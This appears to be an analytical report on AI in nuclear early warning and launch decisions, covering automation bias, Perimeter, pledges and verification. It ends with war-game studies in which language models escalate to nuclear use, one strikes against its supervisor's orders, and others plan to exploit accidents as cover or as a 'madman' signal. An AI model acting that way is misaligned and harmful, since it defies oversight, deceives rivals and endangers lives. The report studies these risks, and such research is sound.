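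False alarms from AI may also look more convincing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI warning systems could reach false conclusions that appear accurate. Software that combines inconsistent data into a single picture could hide the kind of inconsistencies that helped people recognize the June 1980 alarm as false. DIU wants high-confidence notifications even when data are degraded, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). Such notifications are valuable if the confidence is justified, but degraded data are often a good reason for low confidence.

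A confidence score can mislead even if the program makes no technical error. Suppose a model has the same detection and false alarm rates as in the example above. If attacks made up half of its training data, it could give an alarm a score of 99.9 per cent. In the peacetime example, where attacks are much rarer, the same alarm has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who doesn't know how common attacks were in the training data can't tell which figure to believe.

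### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

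Their description may give Aegis slightly too much credit. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had transmitted a military code. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an air attack.

This is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, but the Vincennes crew seem to have misread their system more than they distrusted it. The sensors were already accurate, so improving their accuracy would not have saved the airliner. A clearer display might have, since the crew had to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

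American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 launches during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Breaking Defense. The aircraft were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three airmen died. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to faults in Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that identifies friendly aircraft. They also blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

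Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this were too broad and that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The crew operating Patriot had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry also found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

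Patriot made the first error, but the army had left its crew little chance of catching it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer described Patriot as having a human override, but an override is of little use to a crew with a minute to act and no second source of information.

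*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how the army uses Patriot with how the navy uses Aegis. It finds that training, doctrine and procedure can build automation bias into an organisation, and that organisations can use the same technology in different ways. This supports blaming the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns more on how the army used Patriot than on the three or four people at the controls.

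### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting and published the final version of their paper in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

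After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had ten seconds for the easier ones and seven for the harder ones, and the pictures hid some identifying features. In most rounds, they then received advice that was correct or incorrect at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing.

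The main result was that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers after AI advice. Their chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent among those with the most. People seem to become more willing to rely on AI when they know a little about it, then more cautious as they learn more.

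People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The best performers switched more often when the algorithm was well tested (about 20 per cent of the time) than when it was still in testing (16 per cent).

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, including when they sensibly corrected a wrong answer after good advice, so they don't isolate automation bias. The 2026 study by Kahn and her co-authors is more useful here because it separates good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

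In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Both groups were classed as rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of all the rounds studied, although the researchers acknowledge that participants who kept their answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.

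The result is encouraging about training, but it does not show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, the two groups took the survey three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets chose to take part. A bigger limitation is that participants had only ten rounds with the AI, with no real danger and no history with the system. A warning officer might work with one program for years and see it perform well almost every night.

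A system's long record of good performance may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a danger when the software gives no alert. That would matter greatly if the Space Force's software hid doubtful tracks.

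### What would make the difference?

Independence between warning channels matters most. A government could use machine learning on both its infrared and its radar data while keeping the models, training data and development teams separate. Officers would also need to see each sensor's output before any program combined the two. Separate models can still make the same errors, for example if both teams rely on the same simulated attacks, so testers should look for cases in which both fail. A contract that rewards only each model's accuracy would give developers no reason to look for these shared failures.

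Warning software should make the assumptions behind its scores clear. It could report how much more likely the sensor data would be in an attack than without one, and leave people to judge the political situation. In the base-rate example, that ratio is 990 to one. An officer could mistake this for near certainty, but if the odds were a million to one against an attack before the alert, they are still about a thousand to one against after it. The software should also be able to report that the data are too poor or too unusual for a score. Leaders might dislike that answer in a crisis, but a precise score that the data don't support would be worse.

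A human must also have a practical chance to reject the output. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that stopped so often, and with such unclear error messages, that its operators learned to press a key and continue. Some restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Early-warning officers could form a similar habit of rejecting output instead of accepting it. With 1,200 false tracks for every real one, an officer who dismissed everything would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Filtering would help, but officers would then need practice with the rare errors that got through.

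The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Training could therefore include convincing false alarms from the start, along with simulated attacks that the software misses. Officers would also need access to the original data and to be able to disagree with the software without damaging their careers.

The United States, China, France and Britain have promised to keep humans in control of launch, but those promises do not settle the question of false alarms. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks whether "in the loop" also covers the assessment of early-warning information, and what it would mean if the president's only information came from screens run by a chatbot. The president would still make the decision, but could not independently check whether a reported attack was real.

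DIU's request leaves these choices open. DIU asks for confidence scores and allows an analyst to check each alert, but it also allows automated responses and combines many sources in one system. For nuclear warning, such a system would be much safer as an additional source of advice than as a replacement for the separate satellite and radar feeds.

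## Does automation shorten the time to decide, and would a state let a machine launch?

Good warning software can give a leader a few more minutes to judge an alarm, but it cannot change how long a missile takes to arrive. The greater danger is that governments respond to short deadlines by moving parts of the launch decision into software or advance plans. The Soviet Union did some of this in the 1980s. There is no public evidence that any state lets a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, but outsiders cannot check.

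### Where the minutes go

Missiles fired at American missile silos would take about 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, or about 12 from a submarine about 2,000 kilometres away. If the president wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed, the order has to go out several minutes before the warheads land.

The real timings are secret, so the table uses round numbers that fit public descriptions of the American system. The figures in the AI columns are for software that works well.

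| Step | From Russia | With AI | From a nearby submarine | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Officers assess the warning | 8 min | 6 min | 3 min | 2 min |
| Staff reach and brief the president | 3 min | 2 min | 2 min | 1 min |
| Staff send the order, crews launch, missiles get clear | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| Left for the decision | 12 min | 15 min | 0 min | 2 min |

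AI cannot speed up the first step, because a satellite cannot report a missile until the flame of its engine is visible above the clouds. AI can speed up the assessment only so far, because officers who want radar to confirm the satellite data must wait until the missile is high enough for radar to detect. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile while it is low. Officers could save time by relying on the satellites alone, but they would lose the independent check.

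AI could help more with the briefing. Software can prepare maps, casualty estimates and options while officers are still trying to reach the president.

Automating the launch itself would also save time, but at greater risk. People spend much of the last six minutes authenticating the order, decoding it and turning the launch keys, and their involvement guards against a forged or mistaken order.

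Twelve minutes is generous, since it assumes that staff find the president at once and that nobody argues. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six. The submarine attack is a worst case, because Russia now keeps most of its missile submarines close to home, so their missiles would take longer to arrive. But it shows that AI can do little about a short flight time. A president with two minutes can do little more than accept or reject somebody else's recommendation.

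### Do hypersonic gliders cut the time to single digits?

Singer thinks hypersonic gliders shorten the warning time. A rocket carries the glider to the edge of space, where it separates and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. His examples are Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. He acknowledges that they are not much faster than intercontinental missiles, but he says they steer around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them.

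Ground radar would detect a hypersonic glider later in its flight than a ballistic warhead. A radar at sea level can detect a ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres from about 3,400 kilometres away, roughly nine minutes before it lands. A glider flying at 50 kilometres stays below the horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres a second, it would then reach a target beside the radar in less than three minutes.

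However, the glider begins its flight on a large rocket, which infrared satellites can see as easily as any other. The first alert would therefore come about a minute after launch, as it would for a ballistic missile. The physicists Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated in 2020 that existing satellites could also track the glider itself by its heat for most of its flight. They found that a ballistic missile on a low trajectory could cover the same distance in less time.

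A glider from Russia would thus give an American president about as much time to decide as an ordinary missile, but worse evidence. In the table's example, the order to launch the silo missiles must go out by minute 24 to save them, but a radar near the silos would not confirm the glider until about minute 27. To save the missiles, the president would have to order the launch on infrared evidence alone. Officers would also be less sure of the glider's target, because it can turn. The new American satellites in low orbits should track gliders better, but they use infrared too, so they would not replace the radar check.

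Singer's figure fits some other countries better. Russia has few warning satellites, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have none that could watch for launches around the world. A state that depends on radar might get only a few minutes' notice of a glider.

Cruise missiles may be a bigger problem for the United States than hypersonic gliders. They have no large rocket flame for satellites to detect, and they fly too low for most ground radars to see until they are close. Singer wants arms control to give priority to weapons that shorten decision time, starting with hypersonic ones. A treaty that covered only gliders would not limit cruise missiles or nearby submarines.

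### Who benefits from the time that software saves?

Messmer argues that AI in early warning could lower the risk of war by giving leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. The table supports this argument for the period after a launch. The attacker's software can't make missiles already in the air arrive sooner, so the defender keeps every minute its own AI saves.

Both sides' speed matters before a launch. General Cotton, then commander of America's nuclear forces, said in 2024 that advanced AI provides "decision advantage", which usually means deciding better or sooner than the enemy. His successor said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, quotes both commanders and warns that faster operations could crowd out human oversight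 of key decisions and the plans behind them.

If AI lets one side find and attack the other's mobile missile launchers in ten minutes instead of an hour, the other side may disperse its launchers or delegate launch authority earlier. AI could then give leaders three more minutes to decide at the end of a crisis but take away hours at the beginning. The other side also cannot tell how much of the new software is for warning and how much is for attack, since both use much of the same data.

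Extra minutes are useful only if leaders spend them questioning the warning. Singer writes that leaders tend to lock in on the first ideas they hear. He notes that in the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders considered many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. If software produced a strike plan within a minute, that plan would often be the first idea leaders heard. A government could reduce this effect by requiring staff to explain why the warning might be false before they present any options.

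### Launch on warning creates the deadline

The president in the table has to decide by minute 24 only because the United States wants the option of launching its silo missiles before an attack destroys them. A president willing to lose those missiles could wait to see whether anything exploded.

The United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). About 400 of them, less than a quarter, were on missiles in silos. Several hundred more were at sea on submarines, which could retaliate hours or days after an attack.

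Giving up launch on warning would protect against false alarms better than any improvement in software. A false alarm can lead directly to nuclear war only if a state is able and willing to launch before any warheads land. If no state is, this risk is zero, however often the computers are wrong. A false alarm could still do harm, for example by causing a military alert that frightens the other side.

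Supporters of launch on warning reply that an enemy has less reason to attack silos that might be empty when its warheads arrive. They also doubt that the president would survive hundreds of nuclear explosions, or that orders would still get through. Russia would find it harder than the United States to give up launch on warning, because it relies more on land-based missiles and keeps fewer submarines at sea.

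A president could drop the option with an order to military planners. The order would be quick and cheap, but the other side couldn't see it, and a frightened president could reverse it at once. Physical changes, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, take hours or days to undo. India has sponsored a UN resolution in favour of such "de-alerting" since 1998, as The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports. The usual objection is that in a crisis both sides would rush to put the warheads back, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

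China appears to be moving the other way. BusinessLIVE reports that the Pentagon expected China to keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030.

Neither change would protect the president, because a missile from a nearby submarine could kill him or her in Washington within about ten minutes, before anyone had made a decision. Soviet leaders faced the same problem, so they built the closest thing to an automatic nuclear launch system that any state is known to have had.

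### What did Perimeter do?

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation after a decapitating strike, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can respond. Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. Much of the detail comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, and from *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman. In their accounts it worked roughly as follows:

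1. Soviet leaders or senior commanders switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the high command.
4. If it had detected explosions and lost contact, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, they would send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

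The command rockets are the best-documented part of the system. In a test in November 1984, one of them, while in flight, sent a launch order to a long-range missile, which then took off. The system entered service in 1985, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

The fourth step is disputed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree with Yarynich that Perimeter handed authority to a lower-level officer. Yarynich said that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts after the Cold War, and some described a system that could launch without a crew. Outsiders don't know how Russia has changed Perimeter since then.

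Even if the crew was always there, it may have been a weak safeguard. Stanislav Petrov could use his judgement in 1983 because he had other people to call and could expect radar data within minutes. Officers in the Perimeter bunker would have been cut off from their commanders, and their instruments would have indicated a nuclear attack on the country. It is not clear whether they were free to refuse.

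Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to prevent a hasty launch. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. If he was right, Perimeter relieved some of the time pressure that launch on warning creates.

This argument has some force only while the system is off most of the time and its sensors are right. Once Perimeter was on, a nuclear accident or a single enemy warhead might have met the first condition, and the same explosion could have met the second by cutting the communications links. Perimeter could then have turned a limited disaster into a much larger war without any computer malfunction.

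### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own version of the Soviet "Dead Hand" retaliation system. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They suggested an AI system that would detect the attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance.

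Such a system would go further than Perimeter, which responded only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the capital. A system fast enough to save the silo missiles would have to act on warning data before anything had exploded, so a false alarm could trigger it. Requiring explosions first would make it safer, but would not solve the problem of short warning that Lowther and McGiffin set out to address.

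The United States also needs such a system less than the Soviet Union did. Its submarines can retaliate long after an attack, and it has a line of succession and airborne command posts in case the president dies. ChinaTalk introduces its interview with two former American officials as an explanation of why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, said shortly after the 2019 article that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

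Lowther and McGiffin repeated their proposal in 2024, but there is no public sign that the American government has taken it up.

### Could automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

Perimeter was defensive, and the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not have worked as a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz instead consider a state that announces an automated launch system to coerce other states.

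Nuclear threats are often hard to believe. If Russia threatened to attack Britain with nuclear weapons, British leaders would know that Britain could retaliate, so carrying out the threat would be disastrous for Russia too. The long tradition of not using nuclear weapons makes the threat even less believable. An automated system could make it more believable, because the Russian leader would have made the decision earlier, when it seemed to carry little risk, and would not have to choose a disastrous attack during the crisis.

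Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with members of the British parliament and the British public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

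Answers from legislators are valuable because elites might react differently from the public. But few legislators would take part in decisions during a nuclear crisis, and backing down in a survey has no real consequences. Real leaders might also become more determined when threatened this way. The result is better evidence that automation makes threats frightening than that a state would win a confrontation by using it.

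A real government would also struggle to make the threat believable. The threat works only if the other side believes that the leader can't stop the machine, and no demonstration could rule out a hidden off switch, which most leaders would want. A leader could therefore bluff by announcing the system without building it, and a rival who understood this might ignore the announcement. The most dangerous leader would be one who actually gave up control in order to be believed.

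### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

Singer thinks no leader would let a machine launch, mainly for political reasons. Democratic leaders, he argues, would face a public outcry, and he cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". He argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. He adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

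He also sees little military need for machine launch. Armed forces want AI to find moving targets quickly and check whether they have hit them, but nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners usually choose them in advance. He thinks missing training data and possible enemy deception, which are also problems for early warning, count against machine launch.

The ChinaTalk interview offers some support. Chris McGuire, who was working at the White House in 2021, remembers suggesting a public promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the suggestion odd and asked why anyone would want to do such a thing.

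Some of Singer's evidence is weaker. The Chinese military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear project in a request for proposals. He also relies on how easily Biden and Xi agreed, but Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that the United States had spent a couple of years seeking the Chinese statement. The delay may reflect China's general reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons more than any interest in automating them.

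One reader replied to Singer's article that automated retaliation was more plausible than an automated first strike, citing Perimeter. This is a strong objection to the political argument, because a leader who arranges for a machine to retaliate after their death gives up no power while alive. A dictator might even prefer a machine to a general, because a general with launch authority could use that authority to seize power.

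The same reader expects leaders to consult AI before deciding on a first strike. A leader would probably want to hear from an adviser that predicted events with remarkable accuracy and could answer any question immediately, at least as one adviser among many. Singer replies that leaders would not blindly follow advice that contradicted their own judgement. But advice can also shape that judgement, particularly when a leader has no time to check the advice, and automation bias would add to the effect.

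Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans must make. He also said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

Singer is probably right that no leader will let a machine start a nuclear war. His argument is much less convincing for retaliation after the leader's death, which a nuclear power has already come close to automating. Leaders' reliance on machine advice is harder to judge, because no government would need to announce it and the leader might not notice it happening.

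### What have governments promised?

Britain and France adopted versions of America's 2022 "human in the loop" promise later that year, according to Vaddi. The American promise is broader than most that followed because it covers informing the president as well as carrying out the order.

After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary made the same point. Vaddi would not call this an agreement; he described it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. BusinessLIVE reported at the time that it was unclear whether talks would follow.

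Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025, passed the next month, sets out a policy that AI should not weaken the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Singer accurately writes that the section "calls for" a human in the loop. It creates no penalty, and a later Congress could change it.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved it on 6 November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

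None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to a 2026 commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

Four of these nine states had already endorsed human control in their own words, so their votes don't show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. They more likely object to the Assembly making rules about their nuclear forces. The opening of the UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that intends to keep its weapons has a reason to object to that, whatever it thinks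 about AI.

India took a similar position on 19 October 2026, when its delegate told the disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, 2026), although India had abstained the year before. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit. RSIS is more hopeful and thinks the resolution has created a forum for continuing talks.

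The UN has also begun a broader process on military AI. The United States voted against the resolution that set it up, and Klare (2026) reports that the country was among those that stayed away from the first meeting, in Geneva in June 2026.

Washington has preferred to talk to Beijing directly. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These measures could help after an accident, but they don't restrict what either side automates.

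Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

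Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If "any" decision requires a human, a ship's gun in automatic mode would break the agreement. Both navies rely on such guns. If the rule covers only "major" actions, it would presumably include a nuclear launch, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. That rule might not cover the first shots of a clash between drones and ships. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as major and how much human participation is enough.

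### Why can't anyone check?

Verification has worked for weapons that inspectors can see and count. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base and check how many warheads a missile carried. They could not have checked in the same way whether software could launch that missile.

Nuclear command systems are among the most secret things a state owns. Vaddi calls the way each country is putting AI into its armed forces "a well-kept secret". An inspector who learned enough about the software to confirm that it needed human approval might also learn how to disable it or feed it false data. Engineers could also change the software after an inspection, as they could with a circuit breaker in conventional weapons. A system like Perimeter would be even harder to judge, since it might stay switched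 off until a crisis.

The human part of the promise is no easier to verify. An inspector could see an officer at a desk with a button to press, but could not tell whether the officer would be able to refuse in practice.

Governments could still exchange some useful evidence. Messmer suggests that all nuclear-armed states hold talks to explain how they see the role of AI in their nuclear forces, and that states unwilling to sign a joint statement make their own. A state could also build a physical barrier into its launchers, such as a switch with no network connection that only a person can turn. It could show inspectors the switch without revealing its software. The inspectors would then know that those launchers needed a person to operate them, but not what information a computer had given that person.

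## What happens when automated forces and language models are tested in simulated crises?

Researchers can observe how automated forces and language models behave in simulated crises, though inspectors cannot see what advice a computer would give a leader in a real one. In simulations, automation has sometimes escalated a conflict without anyone intending it, and language models have often chosen nuclear threats. However, the results are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear use in practice, because small changes in the rules or wording have changed them so much.

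### Games with human players

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a single exploratory war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It simulated a conventional conflict in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. Players could choose how much the systems did without human input, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation. These findings suggest that a player who gives machines more freedom in order to look determined also leaves less time to stop them.

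One game cannot show how often this would happen. Human players also cannot act at machine speed, so rules or referees usually decide what the machines do between the players' moves in games like this. The result may therefore partly reflect what the designers expected.

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through a crisis in which the other side shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people on board. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint, which is a reason for more optimism. Because he compared two versions of the same crisis, his result is stronger evidence about cause than RAND's single game.

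A real case fits this result. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

But people flew these drones remotely, and people decided how to respond to losing them, so Lin-Greenberg's games provide little evidence about two automated systems that fire on each other before anyone has time to choose restraint. Governments may also send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot. If drones halved the chance that a shoot-down led to escalation but tripled the number of shoot-downs, the total risk of escalation would still rise by half.

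Shugart's advice to adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even without China is also based on a war game. According to Breaking Defense (2024), CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran the tabletop game with experts, who thought the rules worthwhile even if China agreed to them and then cheated. The experts' judgement is useful for policy, but the game did not test how the craft would behave.

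### The first tests of language models

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of invented nations that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated to some degree early on, and that the escalation was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but in rare cases most of the models used extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

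Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including some built to reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Players first decided whether to let a new AI weapon fire automatically, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their answers. The game had no nuclear options, but the study is one of the few of its kind with a human comparison.

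### Three models and 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged much longer crises between three more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess the other's choice instead of reacting to it.

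A model picked its action from a list of 30 options, which Payne called an escalation ladder. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their original positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions.

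No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was to return to their original positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes that were followed by another turn.

The scoring may explain much of this. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. The changing territorial balance gave the models evidence that escalation helped them win. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win. In a real war between these two powers, the victim would still have had weapons to retaliate with.

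### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. It won six of its eight deadline games. It reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher in all eight deadline games, but in only one open-ended game.

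In one deadline game, two sides competed for mining rights that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The game ended before its opponent could retaliate, but a real government would have to deal with the aftermath of using a nuclear weapon to win a mining dispute.

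The two kinds of game differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. In one deadline scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Another told the models that they had to consider all options because their government's survival was at stake. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The mining game is better evidence for a deadline effect because its scenario did not mention nuclear weapons, although the contest was winner-takes-all.

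These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to work out its answer, so they also differ from the minutes a president might have after a missile warning. But the results show that a model could look safer in a test without a deadline than it would be with one.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The model was told that the change was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. The model could announce that it had made a mistake, but its opponent couldn't verify this.

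Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. That figure reflects the games' design and does not measure how reliable real weapons are. At a 10 per cent risk per action, a model that took ten nuclear-level actions would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had a "madman" window because its opponent might now believe it would escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its gains. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment because its opponent might see both as part of the same strategy. In another, it wrote that an accident might have revealed that it was reluctant to escalate deliberately.

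The rival had to respond as if the action might be deliberate. Opponents rarely backed down after nuclear-level actions in general, so they probably showed little restraint after an accident. A government whose software had fired by mistake would also be disbelieved, and it might be tempted to exploit the fear it had caused.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated its choice. In one game, it had chosen a final warning that it was preparing a strategic strike, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited", on military targets in the disputed territory. The rule raised that choice by three steps. According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text shows that it did not.

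Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. It did so once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that said hesitation meant annihilation.

### Did models launch nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of games?

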